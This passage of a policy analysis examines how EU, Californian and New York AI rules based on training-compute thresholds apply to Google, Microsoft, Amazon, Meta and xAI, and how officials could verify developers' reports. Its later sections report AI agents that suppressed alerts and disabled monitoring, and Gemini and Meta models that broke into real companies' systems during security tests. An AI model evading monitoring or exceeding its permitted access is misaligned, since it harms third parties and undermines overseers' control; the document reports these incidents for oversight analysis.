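Now suppose the company uses the large model only to write training texts for a smaller one, which it releases. As in the earlier distillation example, the small model's total of 6 × 10^24 operations is below both the EU and state thresholds.

The release does not require a systemic-risk notice in the EU or a transparency report in California or New York. The public may therefore be using a product that gets much of its ability from a very large model, with no document describing that model.

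The Commission could argue that the parent is essential to the product because the small model would not exist without it. The company could answer that the guidelines refer to processes essential for "providing" a product, and that it no longer needs the parent once the small model is ready. It could also rely on the exclusion for models used in development. The company's case seems stronger if it used the parent once and then switched it off, but the Commission has the better case if the parent also checks the small model's answers before customers see them.

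In the EU, the small model's provider still has the ordinary duties for a general-purpose model. It must document the training process and data, which may reveal the parent model, but the AI Office sees this documentation only if it asks. In the two states, the parent is a frontier model in internal use, so the company's framework covers it and the state may receive a summary.

### A model that the company finishes and then shelves

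A company may finish a model and then decide not to release it because the results are disappointing, the model seems unsafe, or a better one is nearly ready.

If the company had planned to sell the model in the EU, it should have notified the Commission before training, so the Commission should know about it. It is unclear which duties remain after the company drops the plan. Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notice. The Commission could argue that the model's lifecycle began with training and that the risks continue for as long as the weights exist. The company could reply that a provider is by definition someone who places a model on the market, which it has not done. If it keeps using the model for its own work, the dispute over internal use applies.

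In California and New York, the company remains a frontier developer after shelving the model, and its framework must still cover the security of the weights. But the quarterly summaries cover only risks from internal use, so a company that stores the weights and never runs the model does not have to submit one for that model. It also would not have to report a theft of the weights to either state unless someone were hurt.

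### Whether hyperscalers keep models in-house for longer

A company with its own computers and products can more easily delay releasing a model. Its income from advertising, cloud services or shopping lets it manage without sales of the model for a while. It can also use the model to improve those businesses, as Google has done with AlphaEvolve. If a hyperscaler spends $100 billion a year on computing and a model makes that computing 1% cheaper, the company saves $1 billion a year without selling the model. A laboratory that rents its computers has fewer such uses for a model and has to pay for computing every month.

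Waiting costs money even if the company owns the chips. If a model for internal use occupies 20,000 chips that the company could rent out for $2 an hour each, the company gives up about $960,000 a day, or $175 million over six months. That is much less than the saving in the example, but few models are likely to save so much. Rivals also keep releasing better models, so a model released six months later may attract far fewer customers.

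A company can release a model and use it internally at the same time, so the benefits of internal use alone are not a reason to delay release. They mostly make it easier for the company to delay for other reasons, such as doubts about safety or a method it wants to hide from competitors.

Laboratories that sell little besides AI also have a strong reason to keep a model in-house, because it can help them build the next one. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for six months, and had trained it on Microsoft's computers. Hyperscalers can probably wait longer than such laboratories to release a model, but these examples do not show that they do.

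## How the duties apply to Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX

All five companies have annual revenue far above $500 million, so their duties depend on how much computing they use to train their own models. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has trained a model well above every threshold. Google almost certainly has too. Microsoft's best-documented model falls just short of the European threshold, and its successor probably lies between the European and American ones. There is no established figure for Amazon.

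### What outsiders can estimate

The main independent estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models. Epoch AI grades the precision of each estimate in its table of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A high-precision estimate usually rests on a model's size and the amount of training data. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Epoch AI worked backwards from benchmark scores, a method that gives too high a figure if a developer's methods are unusually efficient. Epoch AI gives no figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but judges that it probably passed 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed an earlier model and OpenAI had more hardware by then.

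With so little evidence, commentators disagree about which companies the Californian law covers. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, counted only three models above the threshold, from developers "like OpenAI and xAI". Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as targets. The Centre's count may include only models with a published compute estimate, which would leave out companies that disclose little. It is also out of date by now, since Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027.

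### Google

Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, on chips it designs itself. Epoch puts Gemini 1.5 Pro, from early 2024, at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is already above the EU threshold. Gemini 4, the newest generation, has no established public figure, but the general trend gives a rough idea. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. Over the two and a half years to August 2026, growth at that rate would give:

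1.6 × 10^25 × 5^2.5 ≈ 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP

That is almost nine times the American threshold. If the 2024 estimate was three times too high and growth was only fourfold a year, the result would still be about 1.7 × 10^26. The calculation assumes that Google kept pace with the other leading developers, which seems safe given its resources.

Google is therefore a provider of models with systemic risk in the EU. It has signed the whole EU Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's list of signatories, and should have notified the Commission of each new flagship model before training. In California, it is very probably a large frontier developer, subject to the full set of duties on large developers. New York's duties will follow on 1 January 2027.

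Outsiders have little to check Google's figures against. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity that five of the largest developers use, but these combine research, training and running finished models. The estimates help to show whether a developer could have trained a very large model, but not how much computing it used to train a particular one.

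Google also rents machines to other developers. None of the four instruments currently makes it report their training runs.

### Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft has published enough about one of its own models for outsiders to do the arithmetic. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the company trained the model's base on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, in a cluster that it operates itself within its Azure cloud. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for any one token, and Microsoft trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives:

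6 × 35 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Someone who mistakenly used all trillion parameters would get 2 × 10^26 and conclude that the model was above the American threshold as well as the European one.

The hardware method gives almost the same result as the correct calculation. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, puts the run at 3.76 million chip-hours at about 20% utilisation. At Microsoft's peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, that is 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Microsoft did part of the work with faster 8-bit numbers, but this does not introduce an error because it measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak. The close match supports the arithmetic, but it is not fully independent evidence because the technical details come from Microsoft.

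This leaves the model about 3 × 10^24 FLOP below the EU threshold of 10^25, before counting the reinforcement learning that followed. If Microsoft trained on every token the model generated, at about eight operations per active parameter for each token, about 11 trillion tokens would take the total past the threshold. Microsoft has not published a total for this stage.

Microsoft used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined their abilities in a single model. Under the counting rules, Microsoft must count all three training runs if it merged the models' weights, but it can leave them out if it used distillation.

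An earlier Microsoft model with 23 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding this to the 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP would give 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. But under the guidelines, the earlier model's training counts as research and is excluded, as long as that model contributed only lessons about how to build the next one.

MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore probably a general-purpose model without systemic risk, though only by a small margin. The original run would have to be 14 times larger for it to count as a frontier model in California or New York.

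Microsoft's conduct fits this classification. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* lists the model as available only in a private preview and leaves the fields for training time, supported languages and output formats blank. A Californian transparency report must state the languages and kinds of output, so the card alone could not serve as one. The card refers readers to the technical paper for much of the remaining information.

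Microsoft has published the training-data summaries that the EU requires for all general-purpose models. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) says that the coding model reached the EU market on 2 June 2026, names Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited as its developer, and lists MAI-Thinking-1 as a model it depends on. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model that is based on the coding model and reached the EU market in July. By publishing the summaries, Microsoft seems to accept that even these specialised models count as general-purpose.

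If Microsoft made these models by training MAI-Thinking-1 further, rather than by distillation, the original 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP count towards each model's total. Several modest rounds of further training could then take a later model past 10^25 FLOP without any single large run.

### Microsoft's MAI-Base-2

The next base model is larger. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September. It has 80 billion active parameters. At the 20% utilisation of the earlier run, the hardware method gives:

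16,000 × 3.28 million seconds × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.2 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

MAI-Base-2 very probably lies between the EU and American thresholds, at least before the further training that was still under way in October. It would have stayed below the EU threshold only if the chips had run at less than 8% of their 16-bit peak, which is very unlikely, and it would have passed the American threshold in the original run only if they had exceeded 76%. If they ran at 20%, the further training would have to use almost three times as much compute as the original run to make MAI-Base-2 a frontier model.

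Microsoft plans to license the weights to trusted partners through Foundry, its platform for AI developers. If it intends to include partners in the EU, it should have notified the Commission by about the time training began in August. No such notice is public, but other companies' notices aren't public either. In California and New York, licensing the weights would count as deployment if the model were a frontier model, but on the figures so far it is not one.

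The abandoned federal rule might not have covered this run either. The run probably used fewer than 10^26 operations, and 16,000 of these chips perform about 4 × 10^19 16-bit operations per second, less than half the threshold for clusters. Microsoft would have had to report the cluster if it contained enough other chips, or if the Commerce Department had counted operations in the faster low-precision formats.

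Microsoft is working on a general-purpose model at the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. Most of the models in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), which the company released in November, are specialised for tasks such as coding, cybersecurity and images. If Microsoft has started a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, it is already a frontier developer, even if no one outside the company knows.

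### Microsoft's framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) began with voluntary commitments that Microsoft and 15 other AI developers made in May 2024. The company revised it in February 2026 to take account of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. It now applies to any model "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", so Microsoft can publish it without implying that it has trained such a model.

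Microsoft tests covered models for early signs of dangerous capabilities during and after the main training run, after further training, before deployment, and at least every six months. If a model shows such signs, a deeper assessment rates the danger from low to critical. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

The framework is less complete on two subjects that matter under the state laws. It tracks loss of control as a danger but sets no risk levels for it, because Microsoft is still researching how to test for it. It also has senior executives make the final decision on deployment but describes no separate review before extensive internal use. Tests during training would reveal some risks before employees used a model widely, but California and New York require a large frontier developer's framework to cover that review.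 Microsoft would be wise to add it before training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

### Microsoft as OpenAI's supplier

Microsoft is also OpenAI's main cloud partner and one of its shareholders. When OpenAI trains a model on Azure, OpenAI is the developer, and Microsoft owes no report on the run under the EU AI Act or either state law. Offering the model to Azure customers does not make Microsoft its provider either. Microsoft's own framework covers other companies' models only if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes them, using more than a third of the compute used to train the base model.

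The law firm Steptoe suggests a developer's affiliates may include its major investors. Even if that is right, it changes little here, because Infobae already names OpenAI and Anthropic among the large developers that must register in New York.

Microsoft may know a good deal that it does not have to report. In October, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told employees that the company's new base model had used a quarter of the compute used for the model that powers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, which relies on a Business Insider report, adds that Microsoft used technical information it had about OpenAI's models to make its comparisons. If Suleyman meant MAI-Base-2, the estimate above would put OpenAI's base model at roughly 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly at the American threshold.

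A second-hand remark from a staff meeting is poor evidence for a figure that close to the threshold, but it suggests that Microsoft could check OpenAI's estimate. Microsoft may have the information through its licence to OpenAI's technology rather than from its cloud records. Either way, only a Commerce Department demand under section 705 could readily make Microsoft disclose it. The European Commission's power to request information about a model applies to the model's provider, which is OpenAI.

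### Amazon

Amazon's main in-house models are the Nova family, which it trains in its own data centres and sells through its cloud service. No established figure exists for their training compute, so they have to be classified by what Amazon does, which so far provides little evidence.

Amazon could certainly afford to train a model past the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That would take about 3,250 H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, and cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many chips and about $140 million, which is still a small sum for Amazon. Microsoft could afford these sums too, but it used less than 10^25 FLOP in its original training run for MAI-Thinking-1. A company that wants a cheap model for everyday use may have no reason to use more compute.

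Amazon has signed the whole EU Code, including the safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. This doesn't necessarily mean that Amazon has such a model or expects to have one, because several much smaller developers, such as Pleias and LINAGORA, have also signed the whole Code and are unlikely to have trained a model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Companies can evidently sign it for simplicity or good relations with the Commission. But signing does commit Amazon to the safety chapter's reports if a Nova model passes the threshold.

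If Nova is below both thresholds, Amazon has only the ordinary duties of a provider of general-purpose models in the EU. If Nova is between the thresholds, Amazon also has the EU's systemic-risk duties, and if Nova is above 10^26, Amazon has the state duties as well.

As a supplier, Amazon is in much the same position as Microsoft. Epoch AI has described the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known AI data centre, although larger ones have opened since. Because Anthropic is the customer there, the site's size does not indicate how much computing power Amazon uses for its own Nova models.

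Suppose Amazon trains a Nova model with 2 × 10^26 operations on one of its clusters, and Anthropic then rents the same machines for an identical run. Amazon has all the developer's duties for the Nova model, and only Anthropic has them for the second model. Amazon would have Anthropic's usage records, but neither state would ask for them.

If Amazon agrees to provide security for Anthropic's model, its commitment is to Anthropic, not to the Commission. Amazon's chief executive may have warned the White House about Anthropic's models in June, but no reporting duty on suppliers required him to.

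### Meta and SpaceX

Like Google, Meta builds large models mainly on its own computers, but it has refused to sign the EU Code. It announced its refusal before the first companies signed. Kroet (2025) puts their number at about 26, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Refusing to sign does not reduce Meta's duties under the Act.

In July 2024, Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If Meta's training compute grew at Epoch's rate of fivefold a year, it would have passed 10^26 FLOP in early 2025. This is less certain than for Google, because Meta replaced Llama with a new line of models in 2026, and the first of these, Muse Spark, has no established compute figure.

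SpaceX is the clearest case of the five because of xAI's Grok models. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data above 10^26 operations, and that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. The Grok 4 estimate is 50 times the European threshold and five times the American one, so the model would exceed both even if the estimate had a large error. SpaceX's revenue makes xAI a large frontier developer even if xAI is a separate company.

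xAI has signed only the Code's safety chapter. The European Commission says it must therefore show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. This is an unusual choice, because xAI accepted the chapter written for the most powerful models and declined the two that apply to every provider.

### Coverage in December 2026

New York's public register should soon make the hard cases clearer. If Microsoft or Amazon is listed, that will be a strong sign that the company has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If either is missing, it may have no such model or may have failed to file.

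A company whose framework is marked "unknown" in the table may still have published one. Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI issued voluntary safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, but these alone do not show that the companies have adapted to the law.

| Instrument or action | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duty to report without being asked | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
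| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Covered | Probably covered, through MAI-Base-2 | Unknown | Probably covered | Covered |
| California, SB 53 | Probably covered | Unknown; its documented models are probably below the threshold | Unknown | Probably covered | Covered |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Probably covered | Unknown, as in California | Unknown | Probably covered | Covered |
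| EU or state reporting duty for supplying a customer's training run | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU Code of Practice | Signed in full | Signed in full | Signed in full | Not signed | Safety chapter only |
| Framework revised for SB 53 | Unknown | Published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Registration in New York | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

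## Checking a developer's reports when it owns the data centre

A developer can mislead the authorities about a training run by not declaring it, or by undercounting the computing operations it used so that the model seems to fall below a threshold. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud provider's records could expose either. If it owns them, officials have to rely on employees, auditors, their own powers to demand information, and outside estimates.

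### What a compute provider can observe

As Heim and colleagues argue, a cloud provider can learn a lot about a customer's training job without seeing its code or data. The table shows who holds each record.

| Record | Who holds it if the developer rents | Who holds it if the developer owns the site |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the job | Developer and provider | Developer |
| Number and type of chips | Developer and provider | Developer; an outside chip maker knows only what it delivered |
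| Start, end and chip-hours | Developer and provider | Developer |
| Power used by the job | Provider | Developer; the electricity supplier sees only the total for the site |
| Training data and safety tests | Developer | Developer |

The provider's records are especially useful for revealing an undercount. If the customer in the first example, billed for 86.4 million chip-hours, declared only 4 × 10^25 operations, that would imply its chips ran at about 13% of their peak speed, and an official could ask why the speed was so low. The bill would not justify a penalty, because there may be an honest explanation. Microsoft reached only about 20% with MAI-Thinking-1.

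### Employees who report

An engineer who schedules jobs on a company's cluster knows more about a hidden training run than any official. California's SB 53 protects some employees who come forward. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report, and is protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

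If an employee sues and shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send each person who reports a monthly update, and show the reports every quarter to directors and officers, except those a report accuses.

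Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a safety researcher, but probably not the engineer who schedules the jobs or the accountant who pays for the electricity. An older section of California's Labor Code protects the engineer and the accountant if they report a suspected breach of the law, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law. The difference matters because California does not require anyone to announce a training run, so keeping one secret is not in itself a breach. Undercounting the compute used in a run usually would be, if it let the company skip its framework or transparency report.

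SB 53's special protection also applies only if the employer is a frontier developer. If a company puts a model's total at 9.5 × 10^25 operations and a safety researcher believes it is 1.1 × 10^26, the researcher's protection under SB 53 depends on which figure is right. The older law would still help, since its protection depends only on what the researcher reasonably believed.

SB 53 does not protect contractors. An earlier version of the bill included them, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom now wants to cover both contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

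The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. This protection is broader than SB 53's. But New York does not require AI developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel or remind their staff of their rights.

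The EU's general whistleblower directive now covers breaches of the AI Act and also protects contractors and former staff. An engineer employed in Iowa might struggle to rely on it.

A single employee with a copy of the scheduling logs could prove that an undeclared training run took place, which no outside estimate can do. But officials cannot count on an employee coming forward, because a run needs only a small team, and its members may not know what the company has told the authorities.

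### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The documentation must state the compute used in training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The energy figure is useful alongside the two compute estimates because a company can support it with bills from its electricity supplier.

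Article 92 also allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It may do so if the information it received was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or by other means.

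An evaluation measures what a model can do, not how the company trained it. If a model with a declared training compute of 8 × 10^24 operations performs as well as others declared at 8 × 10^25, the AI Office has reason to ask for the training logs. The provider may answer that it used better methods or distilled the model from a larger one, and either could be true.

These powers are therefore fairly strong against an undercount but weak against a training run the company never declared, because the Commission can question a provider about a model only once it has some reason to think the model exists. The articles on models also do not expressly allow officials to enter a data centre, so they would have to rely on the records the company hands over.

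### Inspection under the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the American government to inspect premises, for as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Commerce Department officials could count a hyperscaler's chips, read its scheduling logs and question its engineers under oath. No such inspection of an AI data centre is publicly known.

Inspectors visiting the data centre would learn how many chips the company has and what they are doing that day. They would not learn what the chips were doing three months earlier, because a chip looks the same whatever it has computed. They would need the logs to find out, and neither California nor New York requires a developer to keep them. The two states only require a developer to keep the unredacted version of anything it blacks out in a published document, for five years.

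### Auditors

An auditor can stay longer than an inspector and compare more records. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, will require annual independent audits from 2028. California's legislators dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030 from SB 53 before they passed it.

California has since prepared for audits with two laws, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law seems to require developers to hire an auditor, since the state's report of November 2026 recommends making independent testing compulsory.

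California's proposal would require auditors to hold a state licence and send regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature would have to approve the proposal, and its members cannot introduce bills until 7 December.

Auditors who depend on developers for work have a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates models for several developers, told a hearing of the California Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The governor's panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. This would help, but an auditor that wants access to a developer's next model would still have some reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

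The scope of an audit also affects what the auditor can find. An auditor who only checks whether a company has followed its published framework will look at the models the company has declared. To find an undeclared training run, the auditor would have to account for all the company's chips, much as a financial auditor checks all of a company's bank accounts.

A company with 100,000 H100 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Suppose the auditor can trace 43.2 million to a declared training run, 120 million to serving customers and 30 million to rentals. That leaves 22.8 million. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the missing chip-hours could have produced:

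22.8 million × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations

The company could have hidden a run three times the European threshold, but not one above the American threshold, which would have needed about 70 million chip-hours. Alternatively, the chips may have been idle or under repair. The auditor would at least know the size of the gap and which weeks to ask about.

None of these laws clearly requires an audit of this kind. The closest proposal comes from the governor's panel, which wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. A company would have to break down its internal chip use to produce that figure, and an auditor could then check the breakdown. But if the duty to hire an auditor applies only above a compute threshold, a company whose undercount puts it below the threshold will never be audited.

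### Estimates from chips, power and buildings

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from chip sales, building permits, electricity contracts, and satellite images of rooftop cooling equipment. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server power and cooling, so a site that draws 100 megawatts could run about 71,000 of them. Those chips would perform about 2.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

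Epoch AI's capacity estimates show only that a company could have trained a frontier model at a given site. Training makes the site's power demand swing, because thousands of chips pause and resume together. An electricity supplier might notice the swings, but the company can smooth them with batteries, and none of the main AI reporting instruments requires the supplier to report them.

Estimates of this kind are more useful for confirming that a small company is below the threshold than for showing that a large one has crossed it. A laboratory whose only site draws 10 megawatts would need more than a year to reach 10^26 operations, so its claim to be below the threshold would be easy to believe. Google and Amazon have so many large sites that an estimate of their capacity would be consistent with almost any amount of training they reported.

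### The evidence on compliance so far

SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, which rents much of its computing. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were needed only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

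The Midas Project found the alleged breach by comparing two documents OpenAI had published, so the publication duties give outsiders something to check. But OpenAI wrote the framework, ran the tests and interpreted the ambiguous sentence, and outsiders could not repeat the tests.

Attorney General Rob Bonta later began the state's own investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face, announcing it in September and then serving an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

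IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither is a claim for SB 53's own penalties. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the first claim. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count the violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it works.

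OpenAI itself told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of answering the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on the allegations, which OpenAI disputes. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

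If the complaint is accurate, even a subpoena from the largest state's attorney general may not produce detailed records quickly. A cloud provider's records would not have helped much here, because the dispute is over what the agents did and how well OpenAI watched them, not over how many chips they used.

Another detail in the complaint comes closer to an incident that SB 53 covers. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted OpenAI's finding that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts as a critical safety incident only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI published the finding itself, but the public doesn't know whether it also filed a report with the state, because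 such reports are confidential.

Google, a hyperscaler, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until about three weeks later. It had described the first release as experimental, and no law then required the card. Today, a developer that released a frontier model in California three weeks before publishing its transparency report would be in breach, unless the early access fell under the exemption for evaluation.

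No penalty under SB 53 had become public by the start of December 2026. Bonta's office has planned for more technical cases. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that it intended to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Such staff could interpret a hyperscaler's scheduling logs if the office had grounds to demand them.

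### The Gemini break-ins of May 2026

The best case so far for checking what a hyperscaler tells the authorities is a failed safety test of Google's Gemini. In May 2026 the security company Irregular was testing how well Gemini could hack fictional companies in an environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet but was connected to it.

In one test, a fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed a password and entered the real company's service, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). In two other tests, it found login details in public repositories and used them to enter the systems of two more companies. Google says the model stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity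 test gone awry*, 2026).

On this account, the break-ins were probably not critical safety incidents under SB 53, even if the model was above the compute threshold. As in the earlier example of an agent that breaks into another company's servers, nobody was hurt and no weights were involved. No public information suggests that Gemini deceived Google or Irregular about what it was doing. Google says there was no harm. The three companies may have had to spend money checking their systems, but that would count as harm from a catastrophic risk only on a very generous reading.

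New York's law was not yet in force. In the EU, the break-ins would probably not have counted as a serious incident either, because they did not lead to serious harm and were not a breach of Gemini's own security.

Irregular told Google at the end of July, about two months after the break-ins. Google says it made sure the three companies knew. NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks* reports that Google says it also notified "authorities", but does not name them, so it is unclear whether they included California's Office of Emergency Services. Google did not tell the public until 18 September, when it confirmed an article in the *Wall Street Journal*.

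Google saw no need for a public disclosure because the model had done no damage. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google also did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. That view has some merit, since Gemini was doing its assigned task and the fault lay in the test. But other developers were using the same tester, and an office that heard promptly about the first break-in could have warned them all.

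The public would not have learned of the break-ins much sooner under a stricter reading of the law. If the break-ins had been reportable and Google had learned of them on 31 July, it would have had to report them to California by 15 August. The public would still have had to wait for the state's first annual summary, which is due from January 2027 and will not name companies.

The case also shows that an outside tester can be a second source of information when a company owns its data centre. Google learned of the break-ins from one. Neither state requires a tester to report anything, and SB 53 does not protect a tester's staff if they go to the attorney general, because they are not the developer's employees. If Google had run the same test itself, the only outsiders with evidence would have been the three companies.

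CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom asked in his September order how to extend incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hacks. In its November report, the panel recommended a wider reporting duty and a 48-hour deadline. Under such a rule, Google would have had to report in early August.

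### Meta's disclosure

Meta also used Irregular as a tester and had a similar problem. One of its models broke into a real third-party service during the tests, and Irregular notified the developers in late July. Meta disclosed the incident in August, several weeks before Google confirmed its own.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were largely one problem at one supplier, rather than four laboratories losing control of four models. Irregular has confirmed that they were all part of the same issue. If so, the incidents are weaker evidence about the models than the headlines suggested, but they allow a good comparison of the companies, because all four heard about the same fault at about the same time and each decided for itself when to tell the public.

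Meta has refused to sign the EU Code of Practice and Google has signed all of it, yet Meta disclosed first. One incident at each company is too little evidence to say which is more open, but the comparison suggests that signing the code doesn't reliably predict what a company will disclose when the law doesn't require it to.

### Do large listed companies report truthfully?

There is a reasonable argument that publicly traded companies such as Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta will seldom lie to a regulator. Hundreds of people may know about a large training run, and any of them could leave for a rival or talk to a journalist. Shareholders can sue over false statements that affect the share price. The duties are also light, so a company gains little by evading them.

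In the EU, the fines support this argument. Suppose a company with €200 billion in turnover could save €20 million in staff time and delay by hiding a model. The maximum fine is €6 billion, so a one-in-300 chance of paying it would cancel out the saving. The Commission might impose much less than the maximum, but the company would also lose the Commission's goodwill.

The argument is weaker in the United States, where the same saving would exceed SB 53's maximum penalty for 20 separate violations. Shareholders would also struggle to show that they lost money because a model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train rather than 9 × 10^25, so securities law probably does little to keep that figure accurate.

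Large listed companies have also lied to regulators for years when they thought nobody could check. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that reduced emissions during official tests but allowed higher emissions on the road. The deception eventually cost the company more than €30 billion. It began to come to light when researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions while driving them. Nobody outside a hyperscaler can take a comparable measurement of a training run in its data centres.

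A developer that owns its data centre is less likely to lie outright in its reports than to make judgements that suit it. A company near a threshold can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, treat an earlier model as research, or decide that a break-in caused no harm. Its lawyers may sincerely believe that each of these judgements is correct. Most large companies would probably answer a precise question truthfully, which is a good reason to give officials the power to ask for chip-hours, logs and energy bills. However, that power does not help with a model that officials don't know to ask about.
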